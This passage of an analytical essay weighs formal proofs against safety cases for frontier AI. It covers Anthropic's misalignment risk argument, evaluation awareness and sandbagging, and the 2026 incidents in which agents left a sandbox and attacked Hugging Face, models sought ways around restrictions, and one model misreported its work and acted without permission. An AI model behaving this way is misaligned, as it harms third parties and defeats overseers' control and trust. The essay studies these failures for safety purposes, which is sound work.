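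The revised thesis lists one of the critic's objections as an open problem. Someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. Checking the proof can't establish this, however short the checker is. Ammann suggests building on cryptography and methods for tracking where software comes from.

### How much cheaper have proofs become?

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would lead to a great many safety applications. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The original proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, published in 2009, took about 11 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code, not counting work on tools that other projects could reuse.

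The mathematical part of the forecast has held up well. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI systems could prove 56.5 per cent of a collection of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 AI systems had also produced machine-checked proofs for a few open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

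Progress on software has been fast too. In September 2025 a team that included Tegmark reported that the share of Dafny programs that AI could verify had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof from a specification, it succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Most of these programs were short, and AI can now often do work of that size in minutes rather than the hours a specialist used to need.

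Whole systems are harder to verify. Ammann writes that the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of a system and expects AI to change this, but gives no figure for the effort saved so far. In a funding call open until July 2026, ARIA asked what the most ambitious security-critical systems are that anyone can verify today. The many applications that Omohundro predicted were therefore still mostly at the planning stage in mid-2026.

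The specification also remains the weak point when proofs become easier to produce. Dalrymple argued in the interview that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and proving this is trivial. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similar omissions in a firewall's specification are much harder to spot.

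Ammann expects people to spend more effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme is funding tools to help them. An AI could, for example, look for cases where two versions of a specification give different results and ask people which result they want. This works best when people can recognise the right answer once they see it, as with an empty list. It would help less with the DNA synthesiser, because even the biologists may not know which sequences are dangerous.

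## The evidence developers offer for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Nobody has proved that any of them is safe to release, or written the specification that such a proof would need. At the end of 2026, developers decide whether to release a model by testing it, monitoring its early use, letting a few outsiders test it, and writing down a judgement about the remaining risk. They publish much of this in a system card, which accompanies each major release and can run to more than 200 pages.

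### How a safety case works

Several developers want these judgements to become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

A developer might claim that a new model can't give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack. The argument is that such an attack requires certain steps, and a model that fails at them can't help much. The evidence is that the model failed tests of those steps. A critic might reply that the testers wrote poor prompts, or that the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could respond by training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps, the original tests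 underestimated the model and the claim may be false. If the score hardly moves, the rebuttal is weaker, but the critic may still doubt that the tested steps are the ones a real attacker needs.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers have written safety cases since 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the name but little of the method. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results, but gives no argument linking those results to the claim. More importantly, engineers start a safety case when they start designing and maintain it until they scrap the system, while AI researchers mostly propose writing one after training, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because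 of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because it passed a test.

An AI developer who followed this advice could still be worse off than an aircraft designer, because the developer chooses the data and the training method but doesn't know what mechanisms training will produce inside the model. A safety case that covered the whole process would record careful decisions without fully explaining why they should result in a safe model.

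### What Anthropic's "low" rests on

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing something its developers did not intend. The full argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before Opus 5.5 came out. Risk Reports assess all the company's models together, and each system card then considers whether the new model changes the assessment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the final determination.

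The argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic lists four ways the argument could be wrong: models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often, and some misalignment may appear only in situations that testers haven't tried. The right-hand column below relates these possibilities to the claims and adds other results that would count against them.

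| Anthropic's claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly | A model that regularly completes harmful tasks without its monitors noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A serious accident caused by a tendency Anthropic already knew about |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects most situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Signs that a model behaved well mainly because it recognised the tests |
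| 4. Expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some situations is low | Discovery of such a situation after release |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | An agent that gets past monitoring and isolation in ordinary use |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | A test in which a model that is trying to defeat the safeguards succeeds |
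| 7. Anthropic has considered the threats that matter | An incident of a kind it had not considered |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Evidence of tampering with the training |

Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and its alignment test results. It judges that each reason alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

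How strongly a developer's combined reasons count against hidden misalignment depends on how independent they are. Suppose each reason alone would move someone from even odds to 4 to 1 against hidden misalignment. Four independent reasons would give odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of about 0.4 per cent. But if all four depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass, together they may be little stronger than one, leaving the probability near 20 per cent. Programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification failed together for a similar reason.

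Outside testing does little to support this part of the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) states that it did not assess the model's alignment. METR was not paid for the work, and it let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text.

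The rating has changed before. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of the company's most capable public model "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low", because disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. This is evidence that the rating responds to events, but it took real incidents, rather than planned evaluations, to show the company that it had been overconfident.

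Critics doubt that the evidence supports such confident verdicts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether the behavioural scores measure what their names suggest, and objects that the AI models judging the results closely resemble the one being tested. The post does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk "low". It acknowledged that the model's greater abilities weakened claims 1, 3 and 4, but considered its conclusions secure because it had more evidence than it needed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the rating, but worried that updating the same argument for each release makes it easy to dismiss every small change until the argument no longer holds. He also asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind on its biological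 and cyber thresholds.

Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is that AI doubles the pace of its research progress. According to Mowshowitz, the best estimate around the time of the Mythos 5.2 release was 1.88 times, but 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. The system card put the model below the threshold. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

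### Tests that a model can recognise

A behavioural test is evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way in both. In September 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely. So the training may have reduced covert actions less in real use than it did in tests.

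Ordinary training can also increase this evaluation awareness. In one experimental run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

Anthropic now also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, since a model may have it without mentioning it. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each test conversation, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) collected the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The share of conversations with a high score was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. We can't compare these figures with the 20.6 per cent, which came from written reasoning alone.

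If a model can recognise some tests, how much that weakens the evidence depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test scenarios without a harmful action. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such scenarios is below 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it recognised a random 43 per cent of them, and we discard those, the limit rises only to 0.053 per cent. But suppose only 100 of the scenarios gave it a real opportunity to do harm, and it recognised 95 of those because they looked like traps. Only five informative trials remain, and its failure rate when it has a real opportunity could be as high as 45 per cent.

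Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse, since a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Developers can investigate by suppressing the internal signals of this awareness and rerunning the test. Anthropic included such an experiment in the Opus 4.8 system card and described the effects of awareness on the model's behaviour as modest. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, so readers don't know how far to discount the good results.

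The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view of assurance in general. It warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish between testing and real use. It recommended several layers of safeguards, because any one may fail.

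### Did smaller failures lead to repairs?

The prediction from the 2019 forum thread was that lesser failures would come before any catastrophe and that researchers would fix their causes. There has been no catastrophe, so nobody can yet test the first part, but enough lesser failures occurred between July and September 2026 to test the second.

The first case went much as predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work by itself for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something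 nobody would approve. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

On the same day, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

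In August OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack under the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face.

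The replay is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI built the system after studying that attack. KataGo's defences also worked well against adversaries its developers already knew. A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

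Later that month the company cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training.

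These events support the prediction because the failures were survivable, developers made real sacrifices to change their practices, and detection time fell from days to minutes. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that tests can still stop a release, at least when a model doesn't hide its faults during testing.

The evidence that anyone fixed the cause is much weaker. After two rounds of repairs, a model in training still went outside its permitted environment, and a model close to release was more likely to exceed its instructions than its predecessor. OpenAI got better at detecting and containing this tendency but did not remove it. So far, the evidence favours the sceptics on this part of the prediction.

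In some of these cases, the models also made little effort to hide what they were doing. In one that OpenAI described in July, the model said in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around a check. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are well suited to catching such failures, but their success is little evidence that they would catch a model that conceals its plans, which is the case that most worries people who want proofs.

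### Safety cases for training

Before these incidents, developers mostly wrote about the risks of releasing a model, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

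Its guidelines start with training. Developers should check that they don't reward a model for cheating. They should also measure how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if that rate passes a set limit. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the programs that score a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model that learns to write reasoning that scores well would be harder to monitor. Developers should also have models try to break out of the sandbox, keep records that nobody can alter, and be able to pause a run automatically.

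Under other guidelines, staff should write down before a run how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve it. After an incident, the company should look for the root cause and publish what it finds. Mowshowitz thought that fully adopting the guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted a harmful attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give developers many more small failures to learn from.

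The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews for the later stages, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it no longer relies on sandboxes alone.

A formal guarantee might be most useful for this kind of isolation. "No message from this machine reaches the internet" is a much more exact specification than "this model is not deceptive", and engineers have already verified components that enforce similar rules. The proof would still hold only if the network matched its description, and a model can't stay isolated forever if people want to use it for ordinary work.

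### What would count as enough

Someone who accepts the normative claim could agree with everything in Anthropic's Risk Report and still oppose releasing Opus 5.5. Anthropic's claims are explicit enough to check, which is part of what Kosoy wants from a proof. But some are only "somewhat likely", and no theorem connects them to the conclusion.

People who are satisfied with testing would accept less than a formal guarantee, such as a record of failures that developers had understood and fixed, interpretability tools that can detect deception, and tests that models can't recognise. Developers have made progress on each, but the evidence is incomplete even by this standard. Both sides would learn more from a safety case if the developer said in advance which results would stop the release, and if outsiders could check the claims about alignment as well as those about capability.

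California and EU law do not require a proof of safety or set a maximum probability of catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a written justification for considering the risks acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

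This comes close to requiring a safety case with rebuttals, though the developer still chooses most of the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. Its assessments apply to models the company has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

The companies have begun to ask for stricter common rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI wants international standards that include shared definitions of good evidence. Mowshowitz described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to found a standards body by early 2027. On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers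 would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

That proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of the normative claim want, but "demonstrate" here refers to evaluations rather than theorems. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It also hasn't settled who would enforce the limits.
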